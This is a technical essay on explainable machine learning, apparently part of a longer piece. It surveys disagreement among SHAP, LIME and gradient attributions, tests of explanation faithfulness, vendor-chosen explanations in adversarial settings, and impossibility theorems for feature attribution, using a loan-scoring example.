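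Newer comparisons also find that methods disagree. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) explains one prediction of diabetes in four ways. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index against the diagnosis, while LIME counts it in favour. A plain gradient method ranks a family history score first, while SHAP ranks glucose first. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that even TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, which both estimate Shapley values, do not always agree on the direction of a feature's effect.

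Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to people from universities and industry and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Different explanations from equally accurate models

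Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. The study then compared the models' SHAP rankings, using only cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and a logistic regression.

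A tree ensemble and a logistic regression were compared on 200 people in census income data about whom the two models agreed. The tree ensemble's charts mostly showed marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's showed education, sex and age. Someone checking whether the models used sex would have found it in the logistic regression's charts but missed it in the tree ensemble's.

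Part of the gap between model types may come from the explanation tools. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these can treat correlated features differently. When LIME explained both model types on five of the datasets, the drop in agreement between types shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller drop to LIME's linear approximation, which is also possible.

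Two models' explanations can differ without either being wrong, because the models may really use different features, which a faithful method should report. But such differences do undermine the inference from "this model relied on marital status" to "marital status is what matters in these data". Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations across several equally good models before reporting an explanation. When the average over four models was above 0.7, the explanation agreed with that of a fifth model 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. This is useful to someone studying repayment in general, but it doesn't explain the refused applicant's score, which came from one particular model.

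### Error or different questions

Disagreement between explanations of the same model proves an error only if they estimate the same quantity. Two LIME runs with identical settings estimate the same coefficients, so any difference between them is noise. KernelSHAP and an exact calculation of marginal Shapley values from the same reference data should match, so a mismatch indicates an error.

Most of the conflicts above are between methods that calculate different things. In the cubic model at z = 0.8, the gradient is +0.92, so a slight increase in z raises the output. SHAP with a baseline of z = 0 gives −0.288, because the output is 0.288 lower at z = 0.8 than at z = 0. Both numbers are exact, though their signs are opposite. Conflicts can occur even in a linear model. For example, if an applicant earns exactly the average income, income gets a SHAP value of zero, however large its coefficient.

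Krishna and colleagues found a pattern among gradient methods that fits this account. On the data about defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with a version that averages it over noisy copies of the input. Two methods that multiply the gradient, one by the feature's value and the other by its distance from a baseline, also agreed with each other. The conflicts were between these two groups. But differences in what the methods measure can't explain every conflict, because a method can also measure its own target poorly, as LIME does when no straight line fits.

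Agreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *XALIGN* treats it as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, which seems reasonable when nobody has tried to make the methods agree. But *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to set the amount of agreement during training. A vendor that did this could show a buyer several charts that match because the model was trained to make them match.

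### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A data scientist debugging a model can run several explanation methods and learn something from each, but an applicant usually gets one explanation, chosen by the organisation that made the decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation chosen this way cannot serve its legal purposes, such as helping people contest a decision.

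1. The party giving an explanation and the party receiving it often have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so there is no standard by which to show that one plausible explanation is correct and another is not.
3. The provider controls choices that change the explanation, including the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.
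4. The provider can therefore pick a defensible explanation that suits its interests, and the recipient cannot refute it.
5. An examiner needs query access even to check that the explanations relate to the model. With query access, the examiner can test the model directly and does not need the explanations.

The argument does not cover cooperative settings, such as debugging or scientific research, where Bordt and colleagues think these tools are useful. It also does not depend on fraud, since all of the provider's choices may be respectable. In one of their examples, two models agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions but could have quite different SHAP charts for a patient on whom they agreed. In another, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. These examples show that the provider can choose among different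 explanations, but they do not measure how often it could get the chart it wants.

A made-up calculation shows how letting the vendor choose the explanation method weakens the evidence. Suppose any one method gives a favourable chart for 90% of even-handed models and 30% of biased ones. If the city names the method, a favourable chart has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the chance that the model is even-handed from 70% to 88%. Now suppose the vendor can try five methods and show only the best result. If the five results were independent, 83% of biased models would yield at least one favourable chart, as would practically all even-handed ones. The ratio would drop to 1.2, and the chance would rise only to 74%. Real methods applied to one model are not independent, so the evidence would weaken by less than this, but it would still weaken.

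Researchers have also deliberately built models whose explanations concealed their use of a protected attribute, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) recounts. Rawal and colleagues propose a measure to detect such cases.

### Fixing the choices in advance

A buyer or regulator could take these choices away from the provider by naming the method, the settings and the reference data before seeing any explanation. In the calculation above, this would restore the ratio of 3. It would also weaken the claim that no explanation can be shown to be correct. The marginal SHAP values for a given model, applicant and set of reference data have a single correct answer, which an examiner with access to all three can recalculate, even though the question "Why was this applicant refused?" may not. Someone still has to decide which question to ask, and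 that decision will favour some people over others. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) also cites a theoretical result that no single attribution method can approximate models faithfully in all circumstances.

Bordt and colleagues accept part of this reply. They note that researchers have found principled ways to set LIME's width, and that an examiner who can inspect the code could rule out direct manipulation of the explanations. They mainly object that the provider still chooses the model. If a provider has found a network that performs well on its own data, an examiner has little basis for insisting on another one, even if the other would have produced less flattering explanations.

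A vendor that knows the explanation method in advance can look for an accurate model that produces good charts under that method. This search is much harder if the vendor must commit to a model before the buyer names the method, although the vendor could guess that most buyers will ask for SHAP. The buyer could also ask for several methods and require the vendor to hand over every result.

Interests are sometimes less opposed than in the bank example. Bordt and colleagues observe that a provider has more reason to be truthful if it expects to deal with the same recipient again. The applicant may deal with the fund only once, but the vendor probably wants the city to renew its contract. The city may therefore have more reason to trust the vendor's charts than the applicant has to trust the fund's.

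An examiner who can query the loan model does not need the provider's explanations, but may still have a use for the tools that produce them. The examiner could run LIME on the model to find suspicious features, much as the students in the wolf experiment noticed the snow, and then test those features directly. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods, but they insist that the examiner, not the provider, should design and run them.

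## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests miss

An examiner who recalculates a SHAP chart can confirm that the vendor did the arithmetic correctly, but this doesn't show whether the chart is a good guide to the model's behaviour. Most tests of faithfulness change the input or the model, then check whether the output or the explanation responds as it should.

### Deleting and inserting features

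The most popular tests remove features in the order of importance that the explanation gives. For an image, this means replacing the highest-scoring pixels a few at a time with something uninformative, such as black, and recording the network's output after each step. If the explanation picked out the pixels that mattered, the output should fall quickly, so a low deletion score (the area under the curve of outputs) is good. For the insertion score, the test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a quick rise in the output is good.

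Both tests have to fill in the missing features with some value, which often produces an input unlike any the model saw in training. Suppose an examiner deletes "number of past loans" from the refused applicant's record by setting it to zero. The record now shows several missed payments but no past loans. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) recounts an objection by Hooker and colleagues that when the output falls, nobody can tell whether the model lost information it relied on or reacted to a strange input.

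The replacement value can also determine which explanation scores higher, even for a linear model. For example, a model that returns 3 × x1 + x2 outputs 8 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 5. A method that ranks features by slope puts x1 first (3 against 1), while one that multiplies each slope by the feature's value puts x2 first (5 against 3).

| Replacement | Outputs when x1 goes first | Outputs when x2 goes first | Faster fall |
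|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | x2 first |
| Lower the feature by 1 | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4 | x1 first |

Picard and colleagues prove something similar for linear models in general. If the replacement is zero, the methods that multiply slope by value get the best deletion scores. If the test adds random noise instead, only the slopes matter. (They conclude that putting the largest slope first is then best. But their noise is never negative, so adding it to a feature with a positive slope raises the output, and the order with the lowest deletion score is actually the reverse. The winner still changes with the replacement.)

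They also ran the deletion test on a standard image network with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on whether the deleted parts of the image were replaced with a fixed colour, noise or a scrambled patch. Rankings from the insertion test varied less, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the network's training data. The insertion test starts with such an image, so a method scores well if it makes the image resemble the training data within a few steps.

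Good replacements are hard to find. Among the fixed replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. An image generator could fill the gap with realistic background, but if a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute a separate replacement image for each network, one that leaves the network's last internal layer blank. This gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images, but an examiner would need access to the network's internals to use it.

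A deletion test can also fail to distinguish between explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity score of about 0.62 for a boosted tree ensemble with both SHAP and LIME, whether the test removed the top 3 features or the top 82. For a neural network explained with LIME, the score fell from 0.98 with 3 features removed to 0.73 with 82.

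### When the test resembles the method

Some explanation methods score well because they perform nearly the same calculation as the test. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures how much the output changes. The researchers trained a logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble on each dataset, then grouped the results by model accuracy and by whether all three models got the case right or wrong. The table gives the range of the group averages.

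| Method | Faithfulness estimate (1 is best) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.64 |

The faithfulness estimate changes features and checks whether the attributions match the resulting changes in output. Feature ablation often scored close to 1, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the test and the method using similar logic. It was far ahead of the other two methods on this test but about level with them on selectivity, a deletion test that replaces features one by one in order of importance. The three methods' average selectivity scores never differed by more than about 0.04 within a group.

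Average sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. LIME was much more stable than KernelSHAP but had the lower faithfulness estimate in most groups. Stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness, because a method that gave every applicant the same chart would be perfectly stable. Both methods might have done better with more altered copies of the input. Each used only 200 per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776.

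Sarpong and Commey mention a test that checks only whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. SHAP cannot fail this test, even on the two-feature model in which the deciding feature scored zero.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that the problem is general. Many tests make artificial changes to an input and score how well the attribution predicts the model's responses. For any such test, a developer can build a method that gets the best possible score by fitting the attribution to those same changes. If the changes are random noise and the score uses squared errors, the resulting method is essentially LIME.

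Some developers now optimise for the test openly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce image explanations with the best possible insertion scores, so its high insertion score mostly shows that the training worked. Its good results on tests it was not trained for are better evidence of faithfulness. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined computationally heavy methods that use image generators to improve explanations. Using plain random noise as the baseline matched or beat two versions of this approach on deletion and insertion, across three datasets and two classifiers. Another method had a part that its developers trained on the test score, yet it kept 96–99% of its score with that part switched off.

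### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, researchers often use two scores that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence falls when the input is cut down to the small set of words that the explanation marks as important, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those words are removed, so a large fall is good.

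Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model classifies a film review containing the words "awful", "dreadful" and "overlong". Its confidence that the review is negative starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if the review contains "awful" or "dreadful" or both, and by another 0.2 if it contains "overlong", so its confidence for the full review is 0.9.

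| Explanation | Confidence with only that word | Sufficiency | Confidence without that word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "overlong" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

"Awful" has the better sufficiency, because it is almost enough on its own to produce the verdict. "Overlong" has the better comprehensiveness, because removing "awful" hardly changes the verdict as long as "dreadful" is there. Both scores are accurate for this model, and the choice between them depends on whether someone wants to know what was enough for the verdict (sufficiency) or what the verdict depended on (comprehensiveness).

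Some evidence suggests that the scores are useful. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both to evaluate LIME and KernelSHAP on text. It cites a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues that compared these two scores with four others and found that the two tended to favour more faithful explanations. Shanklin and colleagues describe that comparison as measuring how often each score ranked faithful explanations above random ones. A useful score must pass this test, but the test is easier than a buyer's usual task of choosing between explanations that all look reasonable. Calculating either score also involves running the model on fragments of text that may never have appeared in its training data.

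### Retraining and randomising the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained with those features missing, the test inputs resemble its training data.

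But the explanation was about the old model. Suppose that model uses only income, and the data also include monthly spending, which tracks income exactly. A correct explanation identifies income. After the tester deletes income, the new model learns to use spending and loses no accuracy, just as if the explanation had identified a useless feature. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the deleted features held information the others lacked, which is partly a fact about the data. The test also requires the training data and a new model for each set of deletions, so the city could not run it without the vendor's help.

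Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys what the model learned, so a faithful explanation should change too. According to Picard and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues ran the original version of this test in 2018 and found that some methods for explaining image models depended only on the input image. A map that mostly traces the outline of a dog will look much the same whatever the network has learned.

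Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the method's favour. Reversing every sign in a perfectly faithful chart would make it wrong about the direction of every effect, yet it would still pass because it would change when the weights changed.

### Consistency tests on housing and wine

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, is used when nobody knows the right answer but people know how two answers should relate. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb applied it to SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026). They trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best: 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then added a fixed amount to one feature at a time and checked five relations on 50 test cases per dataset. The table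 shows how often each relation failed.

| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the output more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more strongly to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
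| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations contained real information. The rank correlation between attributions and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with roughly 0 for random attributions. The explanations were best at separating the most important feature from the least important. They were much less reliable as evidence of the size of a feature's effect, or that a feature hardly mattered.

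Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation does not necessarily mean the explanation method has failed. In a linear model, for example, SHAP gives income a score of zero when an applicant's income is average. This would break the fourth relation, but the score is correct because SHAP measures the effect of income relative to the average. The results also depend on how much the input is changed, and some altered inputs may be unlike the training data.

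The third relation applied only when two models had different top features, which happened in 10–12% of comparisons for SHAP and at most 3% for LIME. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all the wine models. These tests cannot show whether that feature really dominated those models or whether LIME's linear approximation obscured differences between them.

### Comparing with a known answer

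A simpler test is to explain a model whose workings are known and compare the explanation with them. Researchers often do this with linear models, using the coefficients as the correct answer. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every applicant, while a local explanation should depend on the case. For an applicant with average income, for example, a SHAP value of zero for income would be correct but would score poorly if the income coefficient were large.

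Many of these comparisons use only the order and signs of the features, so they can miss changes in the model. If a model's coefficients change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.99 and 0.01, an explanation that ranks the first feature higher gets the same score, even though the second feature now has almost no effect. In a later paper, Rawal and colleagues argue that this insensitivity hides differences between equally accurate models.

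Tests on images often treat the region a person marked as relevant as the correct answer, but the model may rely on a different region. A faithful explanation of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow, and it would fail the test because a person would have marked the animal. As Oh and Jin note, such a comparison tests the explanation only if the model already relies on the right things.

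A simulation by two Bank of England staff has a related problem. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, and repeated the process 500 times.

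With independent features, rank agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, a feature among the three most important dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that mild correlation makes it hard to identify which features drive a model.

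But the true ranking came from the weights that generated the data, not from the fitted models. A model can predict well while weighting the features differently, and a faithful explanation should then reflect the model's weights. Suppose the outcome is 3 × x1 + 2 × x3, and x2 is a copy of x1 with no effect of its own. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would split the 3 between the two copies, giving coefficients of about 1.5 for x1, 1.5 for x2 and 2 for x3. A perfect explanation of this model ranks x3 first and the other two equal. The true order is x1, x3, x2, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.

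The correlations in the simulation were much weaker than this, so the models probably account for less of the gap. They should account for the least in the linear regression, because 50,000 rows are normally enough to estimate 50 weakly correlated coefficients well. A random forest can more easily spread importance across related features. Comparing the explanations of the linear regression with its fitted coefficients would help separate errors in the model from errors in the explanations. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence that these methods can mislead people about what drives an outcome in the world, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model.

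### From the explanation to the model to the world

Oh and Jin's general account of this difference is that the model approximates the world and the explanation approximates the model. People judge the first approximation by whether the model's predictions match real outcomes, and the second by whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Cickovic and Serafino measured how well the explanation matched the world, so an error in either approximation could lower their score. Two errors could also cancel, leaving an explanation that was wrong about the model but right about the world.

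Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both would not show that the model works the way the world does. The chest X-ray networks' reliance on image markers was easy to discover because the networks failed at new hospitals. A misleading feature is harder to discover if it tracks the disease everywhere anyone can test. For example, if sick patients always lay in a different position from healthy ones during the scan, a model that relied on posture and a model that relied on the lungs would make identical predictions on all the available data. Scanning a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but someone would have to know enough about the disease and the imaging to arrange that test.

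In Oh and Jin's last case, the model's predictions match the world on every possible input. Two such models could work differently inside, so faithful explanations of them would describe different structures. Neither the predictions nor the explanations would show which structure was the world's. Oh and Jin accept that building causal knowledge into the model from the start can work, but point out that this knowledge then comes from the model's designer, not from the explanation. They still think faithful explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

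The last case matters more to scientists than to the city, because two models that agree on every input would give every applicant the same score. The first two cases should concern the city more. A faithful chart could show that the model relies on months at the current address, but not whether that feature will still predict repayment among the city's poorer applicants.

### Scoring explanations by prediction

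Rawal and colleagues designed a test, AXE, to avoid relying on artificial inputs or an assumed correct explanation. It scores an explanation by how well the features it ranks highest predict the model's output.

1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks highest for a given case.
2. Find the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the given case from its outputs for those neighbours.
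4. Repeat for every case. The score is the share of predictions that match the model.

Suppose a model answers yes whenever x1 is positive and ignores x2, and the data form four clusters around (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2). An explanation of the yes at (2,2) can be tested by predicting that answer from the model's answers at points with similar values of the feature the explanation names. If it names x1, these points come from the two clusters where x1 is positive, and the model answers yes for nearly all of them, so the prediction is right. If it names x2, the answers are split evenly between yes and no, so the prediction is little better than chance. A test that shifts x1 slightly would miss this difference, because the output stays at yes until the shift makes x1 negative. A shift that large may produce points unlike any in the data.

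The main trial of AXE used models built to fool SHAP or LIME. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race, but behaved differently on artificial inputs, so that the explanation would name a harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues wrote correct explanations that named the protected attribute and misleading ones that named the harmless feature, then compared their scores in ten settings based on credit and crime data. AXE scored the correct explanations higher in all ten. A score based on changing the top features did so in seven, and one based on changing the bottom features did so in three. Both of those scores rely on artificial inputs, so a model that fools LIME can fool them too.

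This is a good result on a problem that matters to auditors, but the trial favoured AXE. Each explanation named a single top feature, and one attribute determined the model's predictions. Someone also had to suggest the correct explanation before AXE could pick it. In the COMPAS settings the misleading explanations still scored 0.73 to 0.76, and an auditor who saw only one of them might not know that this was low.

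AXE also has limits. It ignores whether a feature raised or lowered the score, so a chart showing that missed payments raised an applicant's score would do as well as one showing the opposite. If a model approves 95% of applicants, even a useless feature will predict most of its outputs. Features can also score well because they predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. If job title tracks sex perfectly in the data, an explanation that names job title scores exactly as well as one that names sex.

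### What a passed test licenses

Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests disagree partly because "faithfulness" leaves several choices open. A tester must decide which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on what the explanation is for. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons. They examined one bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons, and found that the purpose and format of the notice justified some of the bank's choices but left others open.

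Passing a test therefore supports a claim only about the comparison tested. Suppose the vendor deletes the top three features on each chart, fills in values from the city's own applicants, and finds that the score moves more than it does after deleting three random features. If this holds for 95% of applicants, the city can conclude that the charts usually pick out features the model responds to. It cannot conclude that the three features are in the right order, that their signs are right, or that a feature with a score of zero is unused. In the housing tests, SHAP's top feature mattered more than its bottom one 94% of the time, yet a third of the features it scored as unimportant still had a noticeable effect.

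As with explanation methods, the evidence is weaker if the vendor tried several tests and reported only the best result. A 95% pass rate is also an average, so it may not hold for the applicants the city cares about most, such as those just below the 0.50 threshold.

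## Whether an attribution predicts a model's response to a changed input

An applicant just below the 0.50 threshold mostly wants to know what would raise their score. A SHAP chart looks as if it could help, and people tend to draw two conclusions from it. The first is that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the score. In the refused applicant's chart, months at the current address has an attribution of +0.05, which suggests that staying another year would help. The second is that a feature with an attribution of zero doesn't matter.

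Professionals draw the second conclusion too. In a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes practitioners who average the size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with small averages.

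Both conclusions are about how the model would respond if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods and models, neither conclusion follows from the attribution.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance between the two.

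The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One past applicant with a value slightly outside that neighbourhood is enough to meet the baseline requirement. The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the ways in question near the input and continue in straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, and a large tree ensemble, which produces steps instead of slopes, can come very close.

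Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone choosing between two hypotheses. For the refused applicant, who has spent 36 months at the current address, the null hypothesis might be that the score rises with months at the address, within a year either side of 36. The alternative is that it falls. The user's test sees only the attributions, and may toss a coin. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the null hypothesis when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases, meaning the lowest probability over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

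specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Guessing without looking at the chart can already give a sum of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0. So no test that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away until the attribution takes any value the prover likes. To see how, assume that the effect of months at the address simply adds to the effects of the other features, and that half the past applicants had 12 months and half had 60. The SHAP value for months is then the applicant's score minus the average of the scores the applicant would get at 12 and at 60 months. Here are four models that all give the applicant 0.38:

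| Model | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months (applicant) | 48 months | 60 months | SHAP value for months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |

Another year at the address would raise the score in model A, lower it in B and leave it unchanged in C, although the chart shows +0.05 each time. Any test based on the chart must give the same result for A and B, so it is wrong about one of them. Models A and D are identical between 24 and 48 months but have different SHAP values, and in D the value is zero even though the score is rising. This misleading zero doesn't require an interaction between features, unlike the one in the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues.

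The plain gradient, which doesn't use a baseline, does distinguish A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether a model responds to a small enough change. It can still mislead about larger changes. In model A the gradient at 36 months is positive, but after two more years the applicant's score would be 0.36, lower than it is now.

### How often the conclusions fail

The worst-case theorem shows only that there are exceptions in both directions, not how much evidence a chart provides in practice. A positive SHAP value is still evidence that the score rises if positive values are more common among models whose scores rise than among models whose scores fall.

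Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs across a family of models too simple for the theorem to cover. Each model has one feature, x, and outputs axⁿ − x, where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input to explain is x = 1. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the signs are opposite in 25% to 50% of the models.

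Their proof also requires the average of x over the baseline to be zero, a condition that the statement leaves out but that affects the result. With n = 2 and a baseline with half its inputs at −0.8 and half at 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which is 31% of the models. Someone who ignored the attribution and always answered "falls" would also be wrong 31% of the time. If the whole baseline is at 0.8, the attribution becomes 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.56, about 2% of the models. An attribution can be a good guide to the slope if the baseline is close to the input.

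The researchers next tested neural networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three sets of images. On each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and tested all ten on the same 20 randomly chosen cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points, which gave them the correct answers to two questions. The first was whether the average output is higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down. This matters for recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better result. The second was whether varying the feature moves the output more than varying most features does. This matters for detecting spurious features, meaning inputs that a model ought to ignore.

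The researchers then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular tasks, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing, probably because both questions concern small changes. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

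The image results matter less to most users, who rarely ask what one pixel does. The tabular networks were small, and the experiments included no tree ensembles like the fund's. SHAP can sometimes do much better than guessing. In the housing tests by Spieker and colleagues, it did so when distinguishing the most important feature from the least important, but that comparison was easier and did not test the direction of a feature's effect. A buyer who has only the chart cannot tell whether the vendor's model is one on which SHAP does well.

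### What more knowledge of the model restores

Someone who knows more about the model can rule out some of the rows in the table above. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average gives the exact slope, unless that difference is zero. If the vendor guarantees that extra months never lower the score, model B is impossible, but the guarantee then establishes the direction without the chart.

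Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out which restrictions help. They start from everything the user knows about the model, including its output for the current input. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways a model consistent with that knowledge could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
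|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep they are | Functions whose slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Some input with a different outcome | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| The nearest input with a different outcome | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

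The nearest input with a different outcome is informative even for complicated models, because every closer input must have the same outcome as the original. Practical tools only search for a close input, which may not be the nearest, so their results don't guarantee this.

SHAP is also uninformative when the model is a sum of single-feature trees of any depth. It recovers each feature's separate effect exactly in such a sum, but only at the applicant's own value, and a deep enough tree could give any effect at other values. For a feature with few possible values, such as the number of missed payments, charts for enough applicants would cover them all. (The theorem assumes continuous features.) For income, the reader also needs some assurance that the effect does not change abruptly between the charted values.

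Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. This is less bad for users than it sounds, because their definition counts only behaviour that the explanations rule out with certainty. Several hundred charts could still show that some behaviour is very unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave that question to future research.

The positive results are also weaker than they look. The proof for trees of limited depth uses samples with more points than the tree has leaves. An ensemble of 300 trees with a depth of 5 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 1,500, which could have 2^1,500 leaves. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient" for a useful explanation.

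Marginal SHAP can become less informative when the data are restricted. If two features are always equal in real cases, it still averages over inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues show that marginal SHAP can then be uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on each square of a grid.

Restricting the baseline is more promising. If the only reference input is the applicant's own record with 48 months in place of 36, the SHAP value for months is exactly the difference between the two scores. The applicant can then see how another year would change the score, but running the model on the changed record gives the same information without SHAP.

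### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of stating the question precisely, then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it.

The applicant earns $18,000, and the city might ask whether a higher income, up to $30,000, would have got them the loan. If the fund records income in steps of $100, there are 120 higher values to try. Running the model on each one, with the other features unchanged, would show the lowest of these incomes at which the fund would lend, or that there is none.

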